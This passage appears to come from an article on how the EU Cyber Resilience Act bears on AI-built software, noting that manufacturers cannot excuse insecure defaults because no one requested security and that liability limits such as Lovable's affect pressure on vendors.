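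The view that an assistant should build only what the user asked for has a legal limit. A manufacturer of a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act will not be able to excuse an insecure default by saying that nobody requested a secure one. The exception for tailor-made products lets a business, but not an ordinary consumer, knowingly choose something different, such as a server program without its own login.

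People who sell apps may also push vendors to make their platforms safer, because a seller who has to document an app's security for years has a reason to choose a vendor that can supply evidence. A volunteer with a free page puts little such pressure on vendors, and because Lovable limits its liability, a leak from the page may cost the company almost nothing.
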